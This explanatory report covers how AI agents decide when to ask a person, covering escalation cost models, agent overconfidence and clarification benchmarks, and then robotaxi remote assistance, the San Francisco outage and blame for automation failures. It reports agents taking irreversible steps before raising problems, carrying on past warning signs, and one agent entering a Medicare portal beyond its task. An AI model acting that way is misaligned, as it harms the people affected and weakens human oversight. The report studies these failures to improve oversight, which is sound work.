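| Irreversible action | The agent is about to delete a database | Each step looks harmless, and the harm comes from the sequence |
| Low confidence | The agent can't tell which of two price lists is current | The agent is confident and wrong |
| Action outside the task | An agent fixing a login page wants to change billing settings | The agent has misunderstood the task, so it misjudges where the task ends |
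| Cost limit | The run has cost $50 | Deleting a year of records costs almost nothing |

A separate program can enforce a spending limit or halt the agent at any action on a list, so these triggers work even when the agent detects no problem. Triggers based on low confidence or departure from the task depend on the agent's own assessment. A designer can list the obvious irreversible actions but not all of them, so catching the rest also depends on the agent.

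Checking actions one at a time can also miss combinations that should not be allowed. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, points out that an agent may have permission to read a confidential file and permission to send messages outside the company, yet should not do the second after the first. Tallam proposes a checker that tracks what the agent has done earlier in the session, and has tested the core of this design but not a complete system with live agents.

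Low confidence is also too narrow a trigger, because an agent should ask a person before some actions even when it is fairly sure. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built a medical system in which AI agents with roles such as nurse and physician pass difficult cases upwards, sometimes to a human clinician. Agents that asked for a human were often highly confident, and when their confidence exceeded 90%, they had mostly rated the case as high or critical risk. This is sensible, because a 5% chance of error matters more if the patient could die.

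### A rule for when to ask

A simple rule combines the chance of an error with its cost. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, L the loss if it is, c the cost of asking, and q the chance that the person catches the error. Then:

expected cost of acting without asking = p × L

expected cost of asking = c + p × (1 − q) × L

Asking is cheaper when p × q × L is greater than c.

Suppose that a wrong action would lose $500, and that answering a question takes five minutes from someone who costs $60 an hour, so c is $5:

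perfect reviewer: ask when p is above 5 ÷ 500 = 1%

reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors: ask when p is above 5 ÷ (0.136 × 500) ≈ 7%

The 13.6% is the catch rate of the testers in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands. An agent with a careless reviewer should ask less often because asking prevents so little of the expected loss. When p is 7%, the action has an expected loss of $35, and asking this reviewer reduces that only to about $30. An organisation in that position needs a better check or a smaller possible loss, and changing how often the agent asks will achieve little.

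The size of the possible loss changes the answer much more. If it is $50,000, even the 13.6% reviewer is worth asking once p exceeds about 0.07%. This fits the pattern Kim and colleagues found in their medical system.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same threshold for a perfect reviewer. They express it as the confidence below which the agent should ask, which is 1 − c/L, or 99% in the $500 example. Their model leaves out reviewer mistakes because it defines the human's decision as correct. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a version that includes them. In that version, the best policy isn't always to ask where the agent is least certain, since the person may be no better than the agent at those cases.

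The loss from a mistake is usually harder to estimate than the cost of asking a person. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, calculates the cost of a review by multiplying reviewers' time by their hourly rate. It estimates the cost of a missed error as the business the company would lose as customers left. That is a reasonable estimate of the company's own loss, but it leaves out losses to outsiders, such as the operator of the Medicare portal that OpenAI's agent entered.

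### Where the rule goes wrong

The rule treats q as a fixed number, but a reviewer catches some errors far more easily than others. If an agent misreads a contract and puts its misreading in the request, a reviewer who sees only the request will probably accept the misreading and approve. In that case q is close to zero, even though the person's review was needed.

Using another AI model as the reviewer may not help. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models from different companies forecast whether coding agents would succeed at 100 tasks. The models gave the same forecast, success or failure, for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were correct. Agreement among reviewers is weak evidence that they are right if they tend to make the same mistakes.

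The rule also prices each question separately, although every question uses up attention that later ones need. Over a session, the catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell from about 17% to 5%, which would raise the threshold in the $500 example from about 6% to 20%. A needless question can also cost more than the time it takes. Suppose that it lowers the person's catch rate by half a percentage point over the next 40 questions, each about an action with a 10% chance of losing $500:

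40 × 0.5% × 10% × $500 = $10

The question then really costs $15, not $5. An agent can't work this out alone, because some of the later questions may come from other agents.

Finally, p is hard to define for a single step. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that a long task usually has many valid routes, so a single step may be neither right nor wrong. Its agent instead estimates the chance that the whole task will succeed. The rule is therefore most useful for actions with a distinct consequence, such as a payment, and for choosing an approach at the start.

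### Do agents know when they are likely to fail?

An agent can apply the rule only if its estimate of p is roughly right. Kaddour and colleagues tested such estimates on 100 randomly chosen programming tasks. Agents built on three models attempted the tasks, and for each agent, a separate agent using the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work.

Estimates made after the work averaged 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 77% for Gemini 3 Pro and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, while the true success rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. Gemini's estimates before starting averaged 99%. An agent that believed such an estimate would put p at 1% and never ask the 13.6% reviewer. But Gemini failed at 78% of the tasks, so in the $500 example a $5 question would have saved about $53 on average.

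Doubts during the work didn't help predict failure either. The estimates usually fell as the agents progressed, but by about as much for tasks that succeeded as for tasks that failed. *Last Step Matters* (2026) also found that halfway through long tasks, agents' average confidence was 77%, while their success rate was 31%.

The estimates barely separate good work from bad, which is a larger problem than their overconfidence. If you picked one success and one failure at random, the estimates made after the work would rank the success higher only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Overconfidence alone would be easy to correct, because an engineer could learn to read 73% as 35%.

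Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the work was correct, helped somewhat. The share of failed tasks that it rated at least 70% likely to succeed dropped from 72% to 45%. For GPT, the change merely lowered all estimates by about the same amount, but for Gemini and Claude it seemed to lower them more for failed tasks. The review cost about twice as much, at 52 cents a task, which is cheap compared with a person's time.

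Even a model with good information about its accuracy may not use it sensibly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was in that kind of case, and let it act on its own prediction or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 54%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. The models hadn't been told what a mistake would cost, so neither threshold is necessarily wrong. But if a company switches between two models from the same developer, its staff could get far more or far fewer questions without anyone having decided that they should.

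### Do agents ask when something is missing?

Clarification benchmarks test whether agents notice that they lack information only a person can supply. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, a request to count "quick" pit stops did not define "quick". The agents usually could not see the gaps until they had started work. A simulated colleague answered any question about a real gap and dismissed the rest as irrelevant.

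| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, agent has to ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, agent has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

These scores make agents seem to ask less often than they do, because an agent had to close every gap to pass. One that found each of four gaps 80% of the time would find all four in only 41% of tasks. The share of gaps that agents asked about is a fairer measure, but it is still low. It ranged from 24% to 36% on software tasks, and the best result on database tasks was Claude's 61%. Nearly half of Claude's questions on the database tasks missed their target, so a user would also have had to deal with many useless questions.

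In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude noted in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its answer without asking a question.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether agents ask when they should act, since an agent could do well on many such tests by always asking. Its tasks come in pairs that differ in one detail. In one version the agent should act, and in the other it should refuse or ask, for example because two records conflict. An agent scores only if it gets both right, so an agent that always acts or always asks scores zero.

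The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the 263 pairs right. On average, the models acted correctly in 81% of the tasks where they should have acted, but held back in only 59% of those where they should have held back. They were no more careful when taking an action that would change something than when only writing a report, which is a problem for anyone relying on an agent to recognise irreversible actions. In 74% of the failures on problems that emerged during the work, the agent had already seen the warning sign and carried on.

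AI models generated these tasks and helped grade the answers, though three human annotators judged at least 94% of a sample to be well designed. Companies have released newer models since, but these may not have solved the problem, because Liu and colleagues found that models better at completing tasks weren't reliably better at holding back.

### Training agents to ask

Instructions help some models decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models that a wrong decision was four times as bad as escalating, so a model should ideally act only when it is at least 75% confident. With this instruction alone, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly between acting and escalating 64% of the time, up from 62%. When it could also reason at length first, it chose correctly 79% of the time. GPT-5-mini improved from 65% to 87% with both the instruction and longer reasoning.

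Training worked better. After the researchers fine-tuned Qwen on examples that worked through the expected cost, it chose correctly almost every time, including on a type of decision it hadn't trained on. But the prompts still stated how accurate the prediction was. When the researchers removed that figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. It had learned to apply the rule but not to estimate p, which is harder.

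Trinh and colleagues trained a model to notice gaps. They rewarded it for each question that addressed a real gap, penalized it by a smaller amount for each irrelevant or repeated question, and gave it a final reward for the share of gaps it found. The trained model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it had learned something general about when to ask. But the simulated colleague never got tired and the penalty for a bad question never grew, so a model trained this way could still ask a real person too many questions.

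Better design may also help an agent decide when to ask, without retraining. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) reports that a system of several cooperating agents asked few questions on simple coding tasks and more on complex ones.

### What a request should contain

Asking at the right time doesn't help if the person can't tell what they are deciding. A useful request sets out the choice, the evidence, and the consequence of each answer. For example, an agent merging two customer lists might find 340 people who appear only in the older one. If it asked "Shall I continue with the clean-up?", almost everyone would say yes. The table shows a better request.

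| Part of the request | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| The choice | Delete the 340 customers who appear only in the old list, or keep them? |
| The evidence | Links to both lists, and a note that 12 of the 340 placed an order this month |
| The consequence of each answer | Deleting removes their order history for good; keeping them may leave some duplicates |
| If nobody answers | The agent keeps all 340 and finishes the rest of the merge |

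The links let the reviewer check the lists directly, so they may catch an error that the agent's summary would pass on. The agent should also include evidence against the option it prefers, such as the 12 recent orders.

Developers can also train agents for this. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* proposes rewarding questions for how much they reduce uncertainty about what the user wants, rather than for sounding fluent or polite. The question about the clean-up would get no reward, because the agent would learn nothing from the answer.

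### When nobody answers

An agent without an answer can wait, guess, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. Guessing makes sense when its expected loss is smaller than the cost of the delay. Suppose a guess has a 40% chance of being wrong and waiting overnight would cost $100. If a wrong guess means redoing $60 of work, the expected loss is $24 and the agent should guess. If it means sending customers $5,000 worth of wrong invoices, the expected loss is $2,000 and the agent should wait.

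How much a late answer helps an agent depends on what information was missing. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed details from agents' instructions and supplied them at set points during the work. The table shows how often agents succeeded at least once in three attempts on one set of short tasks.

| When the missing detail arrived | Detail about the goal | Detail about which data to use |
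|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

The groups were small, so the differences of a few points mean little. But the drop for goals is large, because almost every later step depends on the goal. If an agent builds a report on calendar quarters when the user meant financial quarters, most of the work that follows will be wrong. An agent that doesn't know the goal should therefore ask at once and do little until it hears back, whereas one that lacks a data source can work on other parts while it waits. Late answers can still help. On a set of programming tasks, agents that learned of a missing constraint 90% of the way through succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for those that never learned of it.

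Agents left to decide for themselves when to ask didn't follow this pattern. In 300 sessions with incomplete instructions, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52%, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Designers can also limit what an agent may do while it waits. Tallam's design can reduce an agent's permissions or postpone an action until some condition holds, and it blocks any action that the checks haven't approved. An agent with an unanswered question could, for instance, keep reading files overnight but lose the ability to change them.

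### Many agents asking one person

When one person serves many agents, their questions form a queue, and the wait adds to the cost of asking. If an agent's delay costs $10 an hour, a half-hour wait adds $5 to the original $5. For the 13.6% reviewer, this raises the threshold from about 7% to 15%. An agent with access to the queue's length could hold back its less important questions.

The person should first answer the questions where delay would do the most harm, which aren't necessarily those with the most at stake. A question about a $50,000 payment due on Friday can wait until the person has answered an agent that has stopped halfway through moving customer records. The situation may change before an answer arrives, so an agent that asks at nine whether to delete a folder and gets approval at eleven should check that nobody has added files to it in the meantime.

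Questions also arrive in bursts, because agents that share a system run into the same problems. If a supplier's website goes down, twenty ordering agents may ask what to do within a minute. Software can group these questions so that the person answers once. This saves nineteen interruptions, but a wrong answer then reaches all twenty agents, so the person should take more time to answer.

### When stopping is safe

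An agent can usually stop more safely than a car on a motorway because little changes around it while it waits, but it loses this advantage if it stops partway through a task. Liu and colleagues asked agents to cancel a flight and rebook the traveller under instructions that contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, leaving the traveller without a flight. They could have safely stopped to ask before cancelling. A designer can prevent this by making the agent confirm that it can complete the later steps before it takes the first one it can't undo. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* makes the more general point that handing a decision to a person is most valuable before the agent commits itself.

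Waiting is also unsafe when harm grows while the agent does nothing. An agent that has rented servers or started an advertising campaign keeps spending money while its question sits unread. One handling a website outage or a network intruder is in much the same position as the car, since every minute of waiting does damage. For these jobs, somebody has to decide in advance what the agent may do without an answer, such as restoring the last working version of the site or disconnecting the affected machine, and test that these actions work.

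## Staffing remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies also have a few people handling requests from many vehicles, which are often stopped in traffic when they send them. A robotaxi has no driver on board, so it contacts someone at a remote centre when it meets a situation it can't resolve. The number of people a company needs there depends on whether their job is to watch the vehicles or to answer requests.

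### Three remote jobs

SAE International distinguishes three remote jobs. A remote assistant gives a driverless vehicle information or advice when the vehicle meets a situation it can't manage. The vehicle still does all the driving, including any fallback. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time without sitting at the vehicle's controls. A remote fallback-ready user backs up a Level 3 vehicle that has nobody in the driver's seat, and becomes its remote driver after a takeover request or an evident failure.

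A person's role depends on their duties, not their distance from the car. In one of SAE's examples, a person stands beside a car that is parking itself, holds down a button on the key fob, and lets go if a dog runs into the car's path. That person is a remote driver because watching for the dog is part of driving.

| | Remote assistant | Remote driver | Remote fallback-ready user |
|---|---|---|---|
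| Who drives | The vehicle, throughout | The person, or the person and a system together | The vehicle, until the person takes over |
| What prompts the person to act | A request from the vehicle | Whatever happens on the road | A takeover request or an evident failure |
| Time to respond | Until the waiting vehicle becomes a hazard or an obstruction | A fraction of a second | Seconds |
| Vehicles per person | Many | One at a time | Few, unless users share a pool of vehicles |

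The remote fallback-ready user is the hardest role to staff. If one user covers ten Level 3 vehicles, each vehicle needs a takeover once in ten hours, and each takeover lasts five minutes, about one request in 13 will arrive while the user is already driving another vehicle. SAE only expects a Level 3 system to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after it requests a takeover. A busy remote assistant can leave the next vehicle waiting, as long as it is somewhere safe.

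Many people call all three jobs "teleoperation". SAE avoids the word because writers use it inconsistently, so a company can say it employs teleoperators without making clear whether they drive the vehicles.

### What a car asks and what the assistant sees

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance works. Six of them run or develop robotaxis, shuttles or the software for them. The seventh, Aurora, runs driverless lorries. In its reply, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compared Aurora's remote assistants to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers.

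The simplest query is about a single object. In an example from SAE, a car stops because something in its lane looks too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to go ahead.

Motional's reply describes a longer exchange, in which a car meets unusual traffic controls in a pickup area, stops, and sends its assistant a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The assistant can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again and moves only if it can do so safely. Motional's assistants see through the exterior cameras and sensors but not into the cabin. Zoox's assistants also see the car's planned actions.

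Waymo's reply lists tasks that range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. In one recorded case, an assistant proposed a route and the car waited before taking it because a cyclist was about to cross. Waymo adds that its cars sometimes send requests even when they could confidently proceed, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers. A count of requests would therefore greatly overstate how often a person influences the car.

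Some companies also let assistants move a vehicle. As a last resort, Tesla's assistants may take direct control of a car moving at 2 mph or less and drive it at up to 10 mph. They are then remote drivers in SAE's terms. Waymo has a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle, but the company told Markey in February that nobody had used it outside training.

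### What the companies have disclosed

The seven replies contain only one usable headcount.

| Company | Assistants on duty | Where they work | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 70 | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | About 9 hours |
| Tesla | Not given | Austin and Palo Alto | 7.5 hours of active work |
| Zoox | Not given | Several US centres | Not given |
| Motional | Not given | Las Vegas | Not given |
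| May Mobility | Not given ("relatively small" team) | Ann Arbor | 7 hours 45 minutes |
| Nuro | Not given | US centres | Not given |
| Aurora (lorries) | Not given | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | 12 hours |

Waymo (2026) reported a fleet of 3,000 vehicles on 17 February, or about 43 for each of the 70 assistants on duty. This ratio isn't the number of cars each assistant looks after, because Waymo's assistants don't watch particular cars. They wait in a common pool, and the software sends each request to someone with the right certification. The 3,000 includes cars that are charging or parked, and the 70 includes the Event Response Team, senior staff who deal with collisions and the police.

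Headcount and staff on duty are also easy to mix up. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Waymo "employs 70 remote operators", but Waymo gave 70 as the number working at any moment. Keeping 70 seats filled all 168 hours of the week takes nearly 300 people on 40-hour weeks, before holidays and sickness. Dividing the fleet by those 300 employees would give about ten vehicles per person, compared with 43 per person on duty.

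Distance driven is a better measure of how much service each assistant supports. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour that an assistant is on duty. This still doesn't show how busy the assistants are, because Waymo treats the number of requests and its ratio of assistants to vehicles as trade secrets.

### How many assistants a fleet needs

Telephone exchanges faced a similar problem a century ago, when the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang worked out how long callers would wait for a limited number of operators. Call centres still use his formula, Erlang C. Its inputs are the load, a, which is the average number of assistants busy with queries, and the number of assistants on duty, N.

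Suppose that a fleet has 3,000 vehicles, each sends one query an hour, and an assistant takes 30 seconds to deal with it:

a = 3,000 queries × 30 seconds ÷ 3,600 seconds = 25 busy assistants

With 25 assistants, the queue would tend to grow without limit, because any time an assistant spends idle is lost and nobody can catch up. The chance that a query has to wait, with more than 25, is:

W = (a^N ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − a)

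chance of waiting = W ÷ (1 + a + a² ÷ 2! + … + a^(N−1) ÷ (N−1)! + W)

mean wait = chance of waiting × handling time ÷ (N − a)

| Assistants on duty | Share of time each is busy | Queries that wait | Mean wait over all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 96% | 78% | 23.5 s |
| 28 | 89% | 46% | 4.6 s |
| 30 | 83% | 25% | 1.5 s |
| 35 | 71% | 4% | 0.1 s |

Thirty assistants would handle an ordinary day well. A quarter of the queries would have to wait, and the average wait across all queries would be six seconds. Cutting the staff to 26 would save four salaries per shift but make the average wait 16 times as long.

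Certification makes waits longer. If half the queries need a skill that only half the assistants have, and the other assistants handle the rest, the 30 assistants become two separate groups of 15. Then 40% of queries wait and the mean wait rises to 4.8 seconds, although each assistant's workload is unchanged. Waymo matches each request to an assistant certified for it, so its 70 assistants can probably handle somewhat fewer requests than 70 assistants who could each answer any request.

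The formula assumes that cars ask independently of each other. If something makes every car ask three times as often, the load is 75 busy assistants and the same 30 people can't keep up:

queries arriving: 9,000 an hour = 150 a minute

queries answered: 30 assistants × 2 a minute = 60 a minute

backlog after ten minutes: (150 − 60) × 10 = 900

A car that joins the end of that queue waits 15 minutes. If demand then returns to normal, 50 queries arrive each minute and the assistants can answer 60, so the backlog shrinks by ten a minute and takes an hour and a half to clear. These figures are somewhat too high, because waiting cars don't send new queries. Allowing for that, about 700 cars would be waiting after ten minutes, and the queue would take about 45 minutes to clear. But stopped cars can block other cars, which then need help too.

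### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation blacked out about a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic signals. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. In a statement reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025), the company said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in these requests had created a backlog. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's Chinmay Jain told city supervisors that the cars had coped at first and that requests built up into the evening.

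Accounts of the scale differ because they count different things. KQED and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote of more than 1,500 robotaxis, but Waymo told the state regulator that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The larger number appears to be a count of stoppages. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reported nearly 1,600 stoppages lasting at least two minutes, or about two per vehicle.

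The city's emergency services also had trouble reaching Waymo. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. According to SFCTA, stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Waymo counted 62 cars that its staff or tow trucks had to fetch, and two that first responders moved.

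The number of dark signals can't explain the backlog by itself. If all 7,000 crossings had each needed a 30-second answer, the work would have totaled 58 hours, which 70 assistants could finish in 50 minutes. Waymo may have had fewer assistants on duty in December than in February, and those on duty also had to help the rest of the fleet. Even so, the requests must have come in bursts, taken far longer than 30 seconds, or gone to only some of the assistants.

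The law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested another possible cause in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written soon after the event. He had noticed that companies in this industry manage their queues badly, and thought that sorting and assigning requests poorly could cause worse delays than having too few staff. Pictures from that night showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. An assistant who answers requests in order of arrival may spend time on a car that can't move until someone frees the one in front. Philip Koopman, the engineer who criticised Level 3, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure".

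Waymo told the supervisors that it had since updated its cars to cross dark junctions better, improved its staffing for large incidents and begun prioritizing problems. It wouldn't give staff numbers. The software change is probably the most useful of these, because hiring for a surge is expensive. In the worked example, handling triple the queries would take more than 75 assistants, most of whom would have little to do on any other day.

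A company can also reduce the number of questions during an emergency. It could have one assistant confirm that a district's traffic signals are out and send that answer to every car there, much as software can group the same question from many agents. It can also take cars off the road. Zoox tells Markey that it monitors its assistants' workload and will make fewer robotaxis available if the workload gets too high.

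Phone lines for first responders need their own staff, because an event that causes a surge in their calls will also increase requests from the vehicles. From 1 July 2026, a California law requires companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds. San Francisco has also asked the state regulator to help make emergency plans a condition of operating driverless cars.

### The wrong answer in Austin

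An assistant who answers quickly can still be wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one such case. Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

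The car had been doing the right thing until a person told it otherwise. It then passed the bus illegally, as five other vehicles did, and nobody was hurt.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, raises the possibility that the assistant lacked a US driving licence or was looking at an outdated picture. Neither seems likely. The assistant was in Michigan, and only Waymo's staff in the Philippines work on a foreign licence. The median delay from Waymo's US centres is 150 milliseconds, and the bus was still showing its signals when the car moved off. The investigators have not yet determined the cause.

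Markey's office has a stronger case when it doubts the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors, as Waymo's car did when it waited for the cyclist. Checking an answer about what something is would be much harder, since the car asked only because its sensors had left it unsure. If the car treats the answer as final, the assistant is the last safeguard against a mistake.

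Rare errors add up across a large fleet. In the worked example, 3,000 cars send 72,000 queries a day. If one answer in 10,000 were dangerously wrong, the fleet would receive about seven such answers a day.

Stricter rules make sense when a remote assistant is asked whether a car must wait for a school bus. A wrong "yes" delays an empty car for a minute, but a wrong "no" could kill a child. Waymo could keep the car stopped unless two assistants separately answer "no". This would add little work because few queries concern school buses, though both assistants might misread the same images.

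A month earlier, Waymo had told regulators that it would recall 3,067 vehicles for a software update after a series of reports that its cars had passed school buses. Better software can reduce the number of such questions, but in January a person made the error when answering one.

### Delay, workload and training

The companies' figures for latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the assistant, vary widely. Markey's office collected them:

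| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Not given |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not given | Not given |

These delays matter more for remote driving than for advising a stationary car. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, Tesla's limit, a car moves about 1.3 metres in that time, so Tesla should be the first company to publish its figure. When an assistant advises a stationary car, an extra 100 milliseconds from Manila or anywhere else is small compared with the several seconds the assistant needs to look and decide. The dangerous delay in San Francisco was the minutes-long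 wait for a person to become free.

Assistants need only be receptive to requests, so they avoid the vigilance problem that Level 2 drivers face. But each request involves an unfamiliar street, and another may follow within seconds. In the Erlang C queueing model, an assistant who is busy 83% of the time works at the same speed all day. In reality, a tired person slows down, which lengthens handling time and raises the load just when the queue is longest.

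Some queries also last far longer than 30 seconds. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, NTSB reported that an assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Waymo gives such work to its Event Response Team. This keeps a collision from holding up the assistants who answer routine questions, but it splits the staff into separate pools.

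Working conditions and training differ between companies. May Mobility's assistants take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's work 12-hour shifts, with lunch and other breaks away from the desk. Training at Motional takes about 60 days. Waymo certifies its assistants separately for each type of request and retrains them every six months. If an assistant makes a mistake, Waymo immediately suspends their certification until they have retrained.

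Waymo judges its assistants on both correctness and handling time. Handling time is a sensible measure for a queue, but it conflicts with correctness when a flashing light is hard to make out. A company could stop timing answers to the most serious questions. It could also mix recorded events with known answers into the queue, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for people who oversee agents, to measure how often assistants get rare cases wrong.

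TÜV SÜD, an outside auditor, confirmed in 2025 that Waymo's remote assistance programme followed industry best practice. The power cut and the school-bus error came soon after, so a regulator should not take the audit as evidence of how the programme handles surges in requests or rare mistakes.

### Does frequent help make a car less driverless?

Markey's office argues that if assistants help often, the cars "still rely heavily on human intervention" and the companies' claims of autonomy are exaggerated. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants help. Waymo replied that the raw number of requests is "not material" to judging its system.

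Waymo has a point under SAE's definitions. A car that requested remote assistance at every junction could still be Level 4 if it reached a minimal risk condition by itself whenever nobody answered.

San Francisco is the best evidence of what Waymo's cars do when nobody answers their requests. Waymo told the regulator that its cars at dark signals "wait until their requests are addressed", and many waited in the road. Smith argues that a car pausing in an active lane in a way a human driver would not is arguably Level 3, because it depends on a person to get it out of a hazardous position. SAE's current text is more lenient and accepts that a Level 4 car's minimal risk condition may be a stop in its path, depending on the failure and the circumstances. Smith has pressed SAE for four years to set a minimum standard, and the delayed ambulance is a strong argument for one. Relabelling the cars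 as Level 3 would not help by itself, since Waymo's assistants can't take over the driving.

Whatever the job is called, the frequency of requests determines how many people a growing fleet will need and how badly a problem affecting many cars at once will overwhelm them. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen as its software has improved, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this. If each query took 30 seconds, 70 assistants could answer at most 8,400 an hour. The fleet drives about 24,000 miles in that time, so the average could be as high as one answered query every three miles, or one a mile if each took ten seconds. The actual rate could also be a tiny fraction of either.

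Waymo reports that its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers over their first 127 million driverless miles. Those cars had remote assistants available, so the figure doesn't measure how safe they would be without them. The assistants probably did little to prevent crashes, though, because only the car can react quickly enough to avoid a collision. They mainly keep the cars moving, which is why cars blocked streets when assistants were unavailable.

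Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told Insurance Journal (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance. Senator Markey's office says he is writing legislation and has asked the federal road safety agency to investigate. Any rule should require companies to report how many requests went unanswered for more than, say, two minutes, and where each car was stopped. At the March hearing, according to SFCTA, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

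## Checking whether the person blamed could have done the duty

When an automated system fails, the person watching it or answering its requests is the easiest to blame. Whether they deserve blame depends partly on whether anyone in their place could have done the job. An investigator needs to determine this after an accident, and an employer can determine it before assigning the duty.

### How blame reaches the nearest person

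A car's crumple zone crushes in a crash so that the people inside don't take the full force. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can protect the technology in a similar way. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame for something they had little control over, and the technology keeps its reputation.

She traces this to a mismatch between control and responsibility. Autopilots now control most of a typical flight, but US regulations still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and courts have upheld this. Certification adds to the problem because an autopilot has officially worked correctly if it gave the pilot a specified time to take control. If the pilot then fails to recover, no certified part has malfunctioned, so only the pilot can be found at fault.

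Elish's earliest case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought the plant had too much water and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident and had kept the reactor running.

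In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which is how pilots recover from a stall, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. French investigators listed the system's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, while American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus had begun replacing the sensors on that model, but not yet on that aircraft.

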